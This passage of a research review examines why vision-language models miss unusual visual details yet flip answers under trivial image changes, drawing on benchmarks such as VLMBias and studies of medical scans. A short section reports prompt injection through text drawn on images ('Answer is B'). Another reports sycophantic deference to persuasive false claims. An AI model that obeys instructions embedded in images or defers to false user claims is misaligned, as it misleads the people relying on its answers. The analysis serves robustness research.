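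Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work as observational and say that it did not test whether a model's internal states cause its answer. That seems too sweeping, since steering is itself an intervention. Steering and swapping answer somewhat different questions, though. Steering can show that adding a vector makes a model follow the picture, but that vector may be stronger than any the picture would produce. Swapping uses only vectors that the model produced itself, so it is better suited to measuring how much influence the picture normally has.

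### Do encoders lose local detail?

The main evidence that visual information is lost comes from Lan and colleagues, who examined how visual tokens change from layer to layer inside a vision encoder. They divided the image into a 4 by 4 grid and used cosine similarity to compare the tokens within each square with those from other squares. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

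In the early layers, tokens from the same square were more alike than tokens from different squares. This local structure became clearer around layers 7 to 9, but then tokens from different regions grew more alike. By layer 23, the similarities between squares were nearly uniform. Lan and colleagues also sorted the tokens into 16 clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the layout of the picture best near layer 7 and less well afterwards.

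Their third measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the tokens occupy. If $\sigma_j$ is the strength of direction $j$ (a singular value of the matrix of token vectors), then:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \bar\sigma_j \log \bar\sigma_j\Big), \qquad \bar\sigma_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. The encoder's effective rank stayed high for the first 12 layers and then dropped sharply.

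If tokens from different regions contain much the same information, deleting three quarters of them should do little harm, as Lan and colleagues had found on POPE. The decoder might also struggle to connect a question about one object to the right part of the picture. Lan and colleagues call this only a possible explanation for the models' insensitivity, and the measurements add little support for it.

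High similarity does not prove that detail has disappeared, because tokens can share a large common component and still differ in useful ways. Suppose that two token vectors both contain the same component of length 10, and each adds its own component of length 1, at right angles to the shared one and to each other. Their cosine similarity is:

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} \approx 0.99$$

The vectors look almost identical by this measure, but subtracting their shared component leaves two parts with a similarity of zero. A decoder could learn to subtract that component too.

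Effective rank has a similar weakness. If one of ten equal directions becomes a hundred times stronger while the other nine stay the same, the effective rank falls from 10 to about 1.6, even though the other nine lose no information. The leg-count probes were 95% accurate on the average of all the encoder's output tokens, which no longer records where in the picture anything was. An encoder can therefore mix regions together and still preserve a count. A probe for small local details, run at each layer of the encoder that Lan and colleagues studied, would show whether the growing similarity destroys any information that might be needed to answer a question.

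The picture pairs in MMVP give more direct evidence of loss. CLIP, the encoder used in many VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, easily confuses the two pictures in each pair. According to Zhang, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces some perception failures in VLMs to blind spots in CLIP. When the difference between two pictures barely reaches the decoder, better use of the encoder's output can help only a little.

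### Different details may fail at different points

Visual evidence may be lost in some cases and present but unused in others, because an encoder may preserve one detail and lose another. A simple probe can detect a fifth leg on a large mammal, which changes a substantial part of the picture. An extra element in a car's badge covers far fewer pixels. Vo and colleagues found that commercial models were much less accurate on modified car logos than on modified shoe logos (0.4% against 17.6%), and suggest that the car logos' smaller size may be the reason.

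A small badge may leave only a weak trace in the encoder's output, or a clear trace that the decoder does not use because the rest of the car suggests a familiar brand, so size alone does not show where the failure occurs. Vo and colleagues also tested the models on each VLMBias picture at three sizes, with the longer side measuring 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels, and accuracy hardly changed. If a shortage of pixels were the main problem across the benchmark, the larger pictures should have helped more.

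The type of information matters as well as its size. An encoder might preserve the number of similar parts in a picture but lose the exact location of one of them, or the reverse. The averaged vectors that Vo and colleagues used are suited to counting, but telling whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate requires location. Success on leg counts therefore doesn't guarantee that the same encoder preserves spatial relations.

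To tell whether a particular detail is lost or present but unused, an experimenter would need to trace it through one model, from the encoder's output to the last position in the decoder, on pictures for which the model gives the wrong answer. The edits should both add and remove parts, so that traces of editing do not reveal the correct count. Vo and colleagues traced leg counts through a model with a very small decoder, and Zhou and colleagues started their analysis inside the decoder. Outside researchers generally cannot run such a test on the large commercial models that fail on the same pictures, because it requires access to the models' internal vectors.

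## Why does the expected answer win?

VLMs tend to give the expected answer when the rest of the picture, the wording of the question or a false statement in the prompt strongly suggests it. For example, when Vo and colleagues removed the background from their edited pictures, the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%.

Probability theory shows how an expectation can outweigh a visible detail. Call the detail that the question is about $d$, and everything else the model receives $c$. If $a$ is the correct but unusual answer and $b$ is the expected one, Bayes' theorem splits the decision margin into two parts:

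$$\log\frac{p(a\mid d,c)}{p(b\mid d,c)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{p(b\mid c)}}_{\text{expectation}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(d\mid a,c)}{p(d\mid b,c)}}_{\text{evidence from the detail}}$$

Horseshoe kidney, for example, is a condition in which a person's two kidneys are fused into one. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) puts its frequency at about 1 in 500 people, so the expectation term is log(1/499) = −6.2. If a scan's appearance is 100 times as likely with fused kidneys as with separate ones, the evidence term is 4.6, and "two kidneys" is still the more probable answer, at 83%. If it is 10,000 times as likely, the fused kidney becomes the more probable answer, at 95%.

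Real VLMs may not combine information this way, but the formula separates two reasons an expected answer might win: the expectation may be strong, or the model may get little evidence from the detail. Most of the experiments in this section keep $d$ fixed and change $c$.

### Knowledge of the subject

The questions in VLMBias are neutral, so the answer "four legs" must come from recognising the animal. Vo and colleagues tested this by removing much of what makes each subject recognisable. In photographs, they used a segmentation program to separate the target from the rest of the picture. For flags, game boards and other drawn subjects, they rewrote the code to remove the surroundings or change them greatly.

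Without a familiar subject, the five commercial models gave the expected answer much less often, but they often still miscounted. Their bias rate fell by 40.58 points, while their accuracy rose by only 21.09 points because other errors increased from 7% to 27% of the answers. The gap was largest for o4-mini, whose bias rate fell by 45 points while its accuracy rose by only 12.

Removing the background may also have made the detail easier to find, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy. But it would not explain the rise in other errors, so a weaker expectation probably caused much of the change.

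Vo and colleagues also strengthened the expectation by printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each picture. Mean accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, with losses ranging from 2.67 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.56 points for o4-mini. When they named the subject in the question instead, accuracy also fell for the two models they tested this way, by 2.41 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.09 for o4-mini.

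More than half of o4-mini's loss came from chess pieces, where its accuracy fell from 44% to 16%. The name made no difference on animals, but accuracy there was already close to zero. A test with an unrelated word in the added strip would help, because extra text alone might distract a model.

If knowledge of the subject produces the expected answer, models that know more might be more biased. Vo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two open families, and the larger model had the higher bias rate in both. The table includes these models and the background test. The percentages for other errors are 100% minus the percentages for correct and expected answers.

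| Models and pictures | Correct | Expected answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial models, full picture | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Five commercial models, background removed | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Pixtral-12B, full picture | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| Pixtral-Large (124B), full picture | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full picture | 17% | 53% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, full picture | 14% | 68% | 18% |

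The larger models were about as accurate as the smaller ones, but most of the larger models' mistakes were the expected answer. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that more knowledge leads to more bias. The larger models may instead know the same basic facts as the smaller ones, such as how many legs a dog has, but give fewer erratic answers.

Two pairs of models are too few for a general rule, and results in other studies differ. In V-FAT, which also tests models on unusual pictures, the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate than the 7B version. Mayer and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference on images of unusual anatomy. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion.

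### Patterns inside the picture

An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks in a cell depends on its distance from the edge. In a 7 by 7 grid, for example, the cells along the edge contain one circle, those in the next ring two, then three, and the centre cell four. They changed one cell, for instance by removing a circle, and asked the models how many shapes that cell contained.

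The models were right 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers matched the number the pattern predicted. Vo and colleagues designed the grids themselves, so the models could not have memorised these patterns from the internet. The predicted number is also not a prior answer in the sense used so far, because nobody could work it out without looking at the picture.

However, this is weaker evidence than the results for familiar subjects. The wrong answers matched the pattern 56% of the time, compared with a bias rate of 94% on the edited animals. Most of the edits changed the count by one, so a model that was always wrong by one, equally often in each direction, would match the pattern about half the time. A model that read a neighbouring cell by mistake could also report the pattern's number.

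The grids therefore suggest that a model can get its expected answer from a visual pattern, but they don't show how strong the effect is. A larger edit would give a clearer result. If the pattern called for five circles and the cell contained two, a model would be unlikely to answer "five" just by miscounting.

### Rewriting the question

Singla and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed the questions. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It wrote three of these from the image plus the original question, smaller questions about the image, or both, and the fourth from the image alone. The team then tested eleven VLMs on the original question and the four new ones.

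The table gives the average accuracy of the eleven models. Another model, Claude, rated each new question from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original and for difficulty. The fourth column is the share of generated answers that human reviewers had to correct.

| Basis for the question | Similarity to original | Difficulty | Answers corrected | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark question | – | 2.50 | – | 57% |
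| Original question and smaller questions from a chat | 3.16 | 3.77 | 12% | 45% |
| Smaller questions written in one pass | 2.83 | 3.64 | 12% | 41% |
| Original question, made harder | 1.86 | 3.76 | 22% | 33% |
| Image only | 1.31 | 4.07 | 43% | 25% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the questions become less like the originals. All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone, scoring from 10% (Phi-4 Multimodal) to 42% (Qwen3.5-9B). Singla and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on the wording of familiar questions.

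But the new questions are also harder. The prompt for the image-only version specified "extremely challenging" questions, and reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's answers to them. Even a model that relied entirely on the image would probably do worse on these than on the originals.

Singla and colleagues also tested six of the open models on the original questions without the images, and accuracy fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. They conclude that the questions require the image, which seems right. But this result also weakens the argument that wording explains the drop between versions. These models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the image-only questions than on the originals. If they could answer at most 9% of the originals from the text, losing those answers would account for only a small part of the drop. However, wording can also help a model that has partly understood the picture.

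Language may still influence a model's wrong answers even if its accuracy is low without the image, because a question can suggest an incorrect answer. Singla and colleagues could measure this by counting how many of the model's wrong answers with the image match the answers it gives without it.

### Rewriting a caption without changing its meaning

A better way to isolate the effect of wording is to change how strongly a text suggests a wrong answer while keeping its meaning the same. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, using captions with a missing word. One caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the text alone suggests "volleyball".

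They measured the strength of the suggestion by running the model without the picture. If $w_{\text{text}}$ is the word it then chooses and $w_{\text{correct}}$ is the right one, the score is:

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(w_{\text{text}})}{P(w_{\text{text}})+P(w_{\text{correct}})}$$

A score of 0.99 means that the model finds its own word 99 times as probable as the correct one.

Fang and colleagues also asked yes/no questions to check what the model could detect in the image. For the beach picture, these included whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer, and whether the women were playing volleyball. The answers make it possible to look only at cases where the model answered every question about the visual evidence correctly.

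The five models tested rarely went wrong in these cases. Depending on the model, 93% to 98% of completions were correct when the score was below 0.99, and 90% to 96% were correct when it was 0.99 or higher. All five did worse with the stronger suggestion, but the differences are small and some are based on very few errors. The largest difference, 7.8 points for the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model, comes from 1 error in 43 cases below 0.99 and 10 errors in 99 cases at or above it.

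When a strong suggestion led a model to the wrong answer, the model had usually already misdescribed the picture. For four of the models, Fang and colleagues compared cases where the model kept the wrong word it had chosen from the text alone with cases where it used the picture to correct that word. The models rejected false descriptions, such as "the women are playing volleyball", 16% to 30% of the time when they kept the wrong word and 53% to 61% of the time when they corrected it.

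These figures partly depend on the question format. The right answer is always "no" for false descriptions and "yes" for the other questions. A model that tends to answer "yes" would do well on the true descriptions and badly on the false ones, whatever the image showed.

Fang and colleagues then used another language model to rewrite captions for each model, changing only adjectives, verbs and prepositional phrases. They kept a new version if it lowered the score and mentioned the same visual content, and if the model still answered questions about the picture correctly. This gave 100 pairs of captions per model, 500 in total.

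In one pair, a Qwen model completed the original caption, "A man holding a __ at the dinner table", with "corn". When the caption became "At the dinner table, a man is holding a __", the model correctly answered "baby". Without the picture, the rewording reduced the odds of "corn" over "baby" from about 269 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so the picture had a much weaker preference for "corn" to overcome.

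Other pairs are less convincing because the rewrite also changes which words fit the sentence. One caption began "A man on a boat __ looking onto the water", and the model answered "watches". When the caption was changed to "A boat is near a man on a boat __, looking at the water", the model gave the correct answer, "dock". The gap suits a verb in the original but a noun in the rewrite, so grammar may explain the new answer better than a weaker expectation about the scene.

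Fang and colleagues say these pairs show that such cases occur but don't measure how common they are, and that the expectation may not be the only cause. Rewrites that leave the score unchanged would be a useful comparison. If those rewrites changed the answer just as often, the models would be sensitive to any rewording.

### Text that contradicts the image

In the experiments so far, the text suggests an answer without asserting it. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested text that makes false claims. Their dataset, ConText-VQA, pairs questions about images with persuasive messages that contradict the images. After one round of persuasion, the performance of eleven VLMs dropped by more than 48.2% on average.

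This large effect may have little to do with expectations about the world. A model that follows a false claim may have read the picture correctly and then deferred to the user. Language models also show this tendency, called sycophancy, in conversations without pictures. To test for it, researchers could ask the model to describe the picture before giving it the false claim. A correct description followed by a wrong answer would suggest deference rather than poor vision.

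Following the text is sometimes right. A radiologist reads an X-ray together with the patient's history, and a good model should do the same. But if a benchmark contains only misleading text, a model that ignored all text would get the best score.

*MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays, keeps the X-ray the same and adds text or visual context from five sources that a clinician might realistically have. The context from each source comes in a reliable and a misleading version. Reliable context should help both a model that weighs it against the X-ray and one that simply follows it, but only the first should resist misleading context.

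When the models had to answer directly, textual context shifted their answers more than visual context did. This suggests that written claims influence the models more than images do, beyond the effect of any added information. The comparison is imperfect because a sentence can state a diagnosis outright, while the model has to interpret another image first.

### Unusual anatomy in real patients

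VLMBias uses edited pictures, and a dog with five legs may look artificial. A model might treat the extra leg as an error in the image, or fail to recognise it because of the editing. Mayer and colleagues avoided this problem by using images of real people with rare anatomy.

Mayer and colleagues' benchmark has 200 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and photographs. Half of them show an unusual feature, such as a sixth finger, a fused kidney or a heart that points to the right. The other half show typical anatomy and come with the same questions, such as how many fingers are visible. The researchers removed any markings that would reveal the answer and chose questions that need little medical knowledge.

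The mean accuracy of the 25 VLMs tested dropped from 71% on typical images to 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students with little experience in radiology answered the same questions. The table shows their average and the results for some of the models. For the bias rate, the prior answer is the one that would be correct for typical anatomy.

| | Typical images | Atypical images | Bias rate |
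|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78% | 26% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 18% | 76% |

The students' results show that most of the unusual features are visible to someone who looks for them. The students made few mistakes on atypical images, but about two thirds of those mistakes were answers that fit typical anatomy, compared with almost nine tenths of GPT-5's. The models failed much more often than the students, usually by giving the answer that fits typical anatomy. They answered "five" 74% of the time when a patient had more than five fingers, and "two" 96% of the time when the kidneys had fused.

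A small gap between typical and atypical images does not necessarily mean that a model relies on the image. Gemma 3 4B had a gap of only 7 points, but it was wrong about more than half of the typical images.

Using real images also has a disadvantage, because the typical and atypical images come from different patients, whereas the original and edited pictures in VLMBias differ mainly in one detail. Mayer and colleagues found that image quality was similar in the two groups, but rare anatomy may still be harder to see. The students' accuracy was 8 points lower on the atypical images, compared with 43 points for the average model, so this difficulty probably explains only a small part of the models' gap. The benchmark is also small. For example, only four atypical images show a heart pointing to the unusual side, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images runs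 from 38% to 50%.

Mayer and colleagues conclude that weak visual representations and strong expectations probably both lead models to give the expected answer. They found that image encoders represented typical and atypical versions of the same body part quite similarly, although averaging over the picture may have hidden local differences. They also asked two models to draw a box around each structure before counting, and the gap remained.

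### Replacing one expectation with another

Mayer and colleagues also changed what eight models expected by telling them that the image might contain rare or non-standard anatomy. Accuracy on atypical images rose by 4 to 14 points for seven of them and fell by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. A prompt that asked the model to act as a medical expert and ignore population biases did not help, so the mention of rare anatomy probably made the difference. But no prompt closed the accuracy gap between typical and atypical images.

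In a separate test, Mayer and colleagues reversed the expectation by giving the models a false claim that favoured atypical anatomy. The models then failed on the typical images and did better on the atypical ones. The researchers infer that the expectation in the prompt influences the answer more than the image does.

The typical images became the harder group once the prompt changed, so the atypical ones are not simply too hard to answer. But a model that repeated the claim in the prompt would also be right about atypical images without looking at them. The test therefore shows how easily text can redirect the answer, but doesn't establish that the models had started to see the unusual anatomy. Similarly, with the milder prompt, an increase in accuracy on atypical images is evidence of better vision only if accuracy on typical images doesn't fall.

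Two further tests suggest that the models' default answer depends on how the question frames the image. When Mayer and colleagues asked whether an image contained anything atypical, most models said yes for the majority of both typical and atypical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it named the relevant feature in only 34.1% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the typical images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of the "yes" answers for them may have been correct.

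Mayer and colleagues also wrote a small set of questions about clinical decisions whose correct answers depended on noticing the unusual anatomy. This time, the three models tested did much better on atypical images than on typical ones. Their written reasoning suggested that they preferred the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy but wrong for typical anatomy. Overall, the models scored about as well as a rule that ignored the image. The researchers consider this preliminary because the results were sensitive to the wording and the answer options.

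A model's default answer can depend on the question: five when asked to count fingers, an abnormality when asked to find one, and caution when asked about treatment. Training a model to give fewer typical answers could just shift it to a different default without making it rely more on the image.

### What is known about the role of training data

The experiments above test how models respond to different inputs, not where the models learned their expectations, although several of the researchers draw conclusions about that.

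Vo and colleagues argue that the expected answers come from the enormous amount of text language models learn from. The effect of adding a subject's name fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. A VLM also learns from captioned pictures, and many photographs with "Adidas" in the caption show three stripes, so it could have learned to link the name with the number from those. The comparison of model sizes is also inconclusive. Larger models may know more, but nobody measured how often the relevant facts appeared in either model's training data.

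Mayer and colleagues likewise assume that typical anatomy dominates the training data, which they did not examine. The assumption is very plausible given how rare the unusual features are. All of their images come from publicly available sources, so the models may have seen some of them in training. If so, this was not enough to make the models answer correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues provide direct evidence for older systems. They controlled which answers were common in the training questions, so they could attribute the drop in accuracy on a test with a different distribution of answers to what the system had learned from those questions.

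A similar experiment with a modern VLM could use an invented animal. Researchers could train one copy of the model on text that says the animal has six legs and another on text that says it has four, without showing either copy a picture of it. They would then show both copies the same drawing of the animal with five legs. If the first copy tended to answer "six" and the second "four", the expectation would have come from the text.

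## When do models react to image changes that should not matter?

VLMs sometimes change their answer when someone shifts a picture by a few pixels, tilts it or writes on it, although the correct answer stays the same. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes" but switched to "no" when they moved the picture two pixels to the left.

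The same model can ignore an edit that matters and react to one that doesn't. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered correctly on an original VLMBias picture, it changed its answer on the edited version only 5% of the time. It changed its answer 14% of the time when Rosenfeld and colleagues tilted photographs by 30 degrees.

The two tests use very different questions. VLMBias questions have a strong expected answer, while the photographs in the other test came from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers. The comparison shows that one model can ignore a change that matters and also react to one that shouldn't, but it doesn't show that the model generally reacts more to tilts than to extra legs.

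### Shifts, rotations and text on the picture

Wani and colleagues measured how often each kind of image change altered Qwen3-VL-2B's answers on SEED-Bench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They averaged the results of four runs of 3,500 pictures each. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling could not change it.

| Change to the picture | Flip rate per altered version | Pictures with at least one flip |
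|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Rescaling by a factor of 0.9 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Empty box | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Box with random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Box with an instruction such as "Answer is B" | 19.2% | 23.9% |

The share of pictures with at least one flip depends on how many versions of each picture are tested. Each picture had at least 24 altered versions, and the overall flip rate was 7.9%. If flips were spread randomly across pictures, about 86% of pictures would have had at least one. The actual share was 37.6%, so the flips were concentrated in a minority of pictures.

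The 19.2% figure is for instructions that named an option the model had not chosen. Random text in the same box changed far fewer answers, so the instruction's meaning must account for most of the effect. Wani and colleagues describe the use of such instructions as a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in the material a model is processing.

The command's effect depended on the model's original answer. When the model had been right, an instruction to choose a wrong option made it wrong only 10.7% of the time. When it had been wrong, 22% of the instructions led it to the right answer. Only one in three of these instructions named the correct option, so complete obedience would have given 33%, and Wani and colleagues treat the lower figure as resistance. But if all the corrections came from instructions that named the correct option, the model followed those about two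 thirds of the time. The text seems to have had more influence when the model's original answer was uncertain or the picture supported the new one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a much larger effect on GPT-4o, where overlaid text changed the answer at least once on 92% of the pictures. However, two of their six phrases told the model to answer "I don't know" or "Maybe". A model that followed those two instructions and ignored the other four phrases would change its answer at least once on every picture, but on only 33% of the altered versions. GPT-4o changed its answer on 34% of them, so following those two instructions could explain most of the result.

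Models that write out their reasoning before answering still react to irrelevant changes in an image. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that distracting text drawn in a picture lowers these models' accuracy without making their reasoning much longer.

Larger models were not more stable in the tests by Wani and colleagues. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version (53% versus 47%), but it also had at least one flip on more of the pictures (67% versus 47%). The smallest LLaVA-OneVision was the most stable of the eight models, with flips on only 20% of the pictures, but it was also the least accurate. Its accuracy was 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

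### Does the correct answer really stay the same?

Some of these image changes can alter the correct answer. Rotation matters for a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", and cropping can remove something at the edge. If many of the changed answers came from such questions, the models would be less unstable than they appear.

To test rotation, Rosenfeld and colleagues used another language model to separate questions that depend on an image's orientation from those that don't, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation questions changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

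Their results for different types of SEED-Bench question suggest that small shifts rarely change the correct answer either. Sideways shifts produced at least one flip on 23% of the questions about spatial relations and 22% of those about an object's attributes, such as its colour, which a shift of a few pixels cannot change. Counting questions had the highest rate of the purely visual types, at 31%.

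Wani and colleagues did not separate their flips by question type, but they also tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 100 pictures from another dataset, using changes that cannot move anything in the image. Blur changed 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, similar to the rates for shifts and rescaling. But blur and compression can destroy fine detail. Changes in brightness and contrast are less likely to do so, and they altered at most 1.8% of the answers.

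### Putting brain scans in a different order

Some questions need many images, and the order of those images should not always matter. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and the other half had tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body. Tissue tests had confirmed every diagnosis.

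An MRI scan of the head is a stack of images, each showing one slice. The models received the slices one at a time and had to name the type of tumour or answer "unsure". Khoramfar and colleagues then reversed the order of the slices without altering any of them. They used T1 scans with a contrast agent, which highlights the active part of the tumour, and T2 scans, which show swelling well.

| Model | T1 with contrast: original accuracy | T1 with contrast: flips after reversal | T2: original accuracy | T2: flips after reversal |
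|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 11.1% | 63.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 52.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0% | 7.8% | 45.6% | 16.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6% | 23.9% | 47.8% | 48.9% |

MedGemma, a model that Google adapted for medicine, also has a flip rate of 67.8% in this study, but that figure comes from swapping the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt, not from changing the image.

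The T2 results correspond to 19 changed answers for Gemini and 13 for GPT-5.4, but the reversal may not have caused all of these changes. Khoramfar and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which minimises random variation, but commercial models can still give different answers to identical requests. They report no repeated runs on scans in the original order, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed without the reversal. They tested three random orders with three of the models, but those runs also changed the input. MedGemma's 48.9% is probably too high for run-to-run variation to explain, but GPT-5.4's 5.6% on T1 scans represents only five patients.

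Of GPT-5.4's 13 changed answers on T2 scans, 10 went from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, which would raise its accuracy from 52% to 60%. The reversal therefore did not simply make the scans harder to read. All four models changed more answers on T2 scans, where they were also less accurate. GPT-5.4's original accuracy on these scans was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common diagnoses, so many of its answers may have been weakly supported even before the reversal.

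The models also reported which side of the brain contained the tumour, and GPT-5.4 switched sides on 20.5% of the T2 scans after the reversal. This is a less clean test than the diagnosis because reversing the slices produces a mirror image of the head, so a model that used their order to work out the viewing direction could reasonably switch sides.

In the same study, Gemini reacted to the order of the slices on some scans, yet it often gave a diagnosis when the main evidence was gone. When Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, Gemini still named a tumour type for 58.9% of the T1 scans and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%. The remaining slices might contain indirect signs of a tumour, but the prompt explicitly allowed the models to answer "unsure".

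### Internal changes behind a stable answer

A model's internal vectors can change even when its answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues compared the vectors in the decoder's last layer before and after each image change. In Qwen3-VL-2B, at the last position before an open-ended answer, shifting the image barely changed the vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity was 0.96 with rotation and 0.87 with written instructions.

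Wani and colleagues judged the size of such a change by comparing it with the distance between unrelated pictures. When the model answered in its own words, shifts moved the answer vectors by 4% of that distance, rotations by 9% and written instructions by 78%. They conclude that overlaid text can move the model's internal state towards the region of unrelated pictures even when the answer stays the same.

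The 78% figure only weakly supports this conclusion. It averages all the pictures, including those where the answer changed. It also comes from the vectors of the words the model wrote, so different wording alone would produce a large distance. The effect did not recur in Gemma 3, where the corresponding figures were about 18% for the 4B model and 21% for the 12B model.

The vectors taken before the model answers avoid the problem of wording, but they should change when someone writes on the picture, even if the model reads the text, recognises that it is irrelevant and answers correctly. An internal change that doesn't affect the answer is a failure when the image has an added fifth leg, but it may be what we want when the image has an irrelevant label.

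A falling decision margin would be better evidence of hidden instability, because it would mean the stable answer was closer to changing. Wani and colleagues show that margins on individual pictures fall steadily as they add random noise, before any answer changes. They don't report how much shifts, rotations and text reduce the margins of answers that stayed the same.

For each of several hundred questions, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared an altered picture that changed the answer with one that did not. The internal vectors moved further, on average, at every layer when the answer changed. The difference shrank in the last layers, where they had expected it to be large. This comparison doesn't show whether the larger movement causes the answer to change.

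### Robots that follow the picture and ignore the words

The failures on counterfactual images might suggest that these models generally favor text over images, and some evidence from ordinary VLMs fits this. *MoGround* (2026) describes a test in which irrelevant captions distracted models from answers they should have taken from a picture, while an added picture almost never changed an answer they could take from a caption. However, the models scored 100% on the caption questions from the text alone, so they may have been too certain of those answers for a picture to change them.

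Robot-control models are a counterexample. A vision-language-action model is a VLM further trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere. All three completed at least 94% of the tasks they had been trained on. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69%, $\pi_{0.5}$ 52% and $\pi_0$ 18%.

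In most of the tasks, the scene shows what the robot has to do, so the model can succeed without the instruction, just as a VLM can answer without an image. In the one group of tasks where the scene stays the same and only the instruction varies, the success rate without the instruction fell to 10% or less.

Fang and colleagues then gave the robots new, feasible instructions in the familiar scenes. On average, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 13% of attempts and the old one in 61%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 79%. Completing the old task shows that the instruction had too little influence, whereas failing at the new one could mean only that the robot lacked the skill.

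Removing the object from the old task improved performance on the new one. Across the three models, the gripper touched the object named in the instruction in 64% of attempts, up from 39%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Removing an unrelated object would be a useful control, because a less cluttered scene might also make the new task easier.

Fang and colleagues describe the choice of an action $a$, given a camera image $o$ and an instruction $l$, with the same kind of formula that separates expectation from evidence in a VLM:

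$$P(a\mid o,l)\;\propto\;\underbrace{P(a\mid o)}_{\text{expectation from the scene}}\cdot\underbrace{P(l\mid a,o)}_{\text{evidence from the instruction}}$$

Unlike with the five-legged dog, the expectation here comes from the picture, and the model has to follow the words despite it. A more plausible general rule is that a model favours whichever input, text or image, predicted the right output during training.

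The researchers also suggest that visual tokens may outweigh the instruction because there are so many more of them. That can't be a sufficient explanation, since ordinary VLMs also receive far more visual tokens than words in a short question, yet they often give the answer that the text suggests.

A small experiment with a real robot suggests that training affects how closely a model follows instructions. Fang and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and varied the number of demonstrations of alternative tasks. Across four alternative tasks, the model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. The extra demonstrations also taught the model how to do the tasks, so better instruction following may not explain all of the gain.

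### What could make a model both insensitive and unstable?

The two failures are compatible because a flip depends on how secure the answer was as well as on how much the image change affects the model. Let $m$ be the margin of the model's current answer over its closest rival, and $d$ the amount by which an image change alters that margin. The rival takes over when:

$$m + d < 0$$

In the invented example of the five-legged dog, the extra leg lowers the margin by 3.67, from 4.59 to 0.92, so the answer stays the same. If the margin on another question starts at only 0.3, a slight rotation that lowers it by 0.5 changes the answer.

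The results from Rosenfeld and colleagues fit this explanation. On NaturalBench, the stability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers correlated with its confidence at 0.76. The model's accuracy was 79% overall and 88% on the 71% of pictures where its answers were visually stable. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% on the unstable pictures, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

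But this evidence is only correlational, and the butterfly example doesn't fit well, because tiny shifts changed the probability of "yes" by large amounts, not just enough to cross 50%. Weakly supported answers may explain many flips, but something else must make the probabilities swing so widely.

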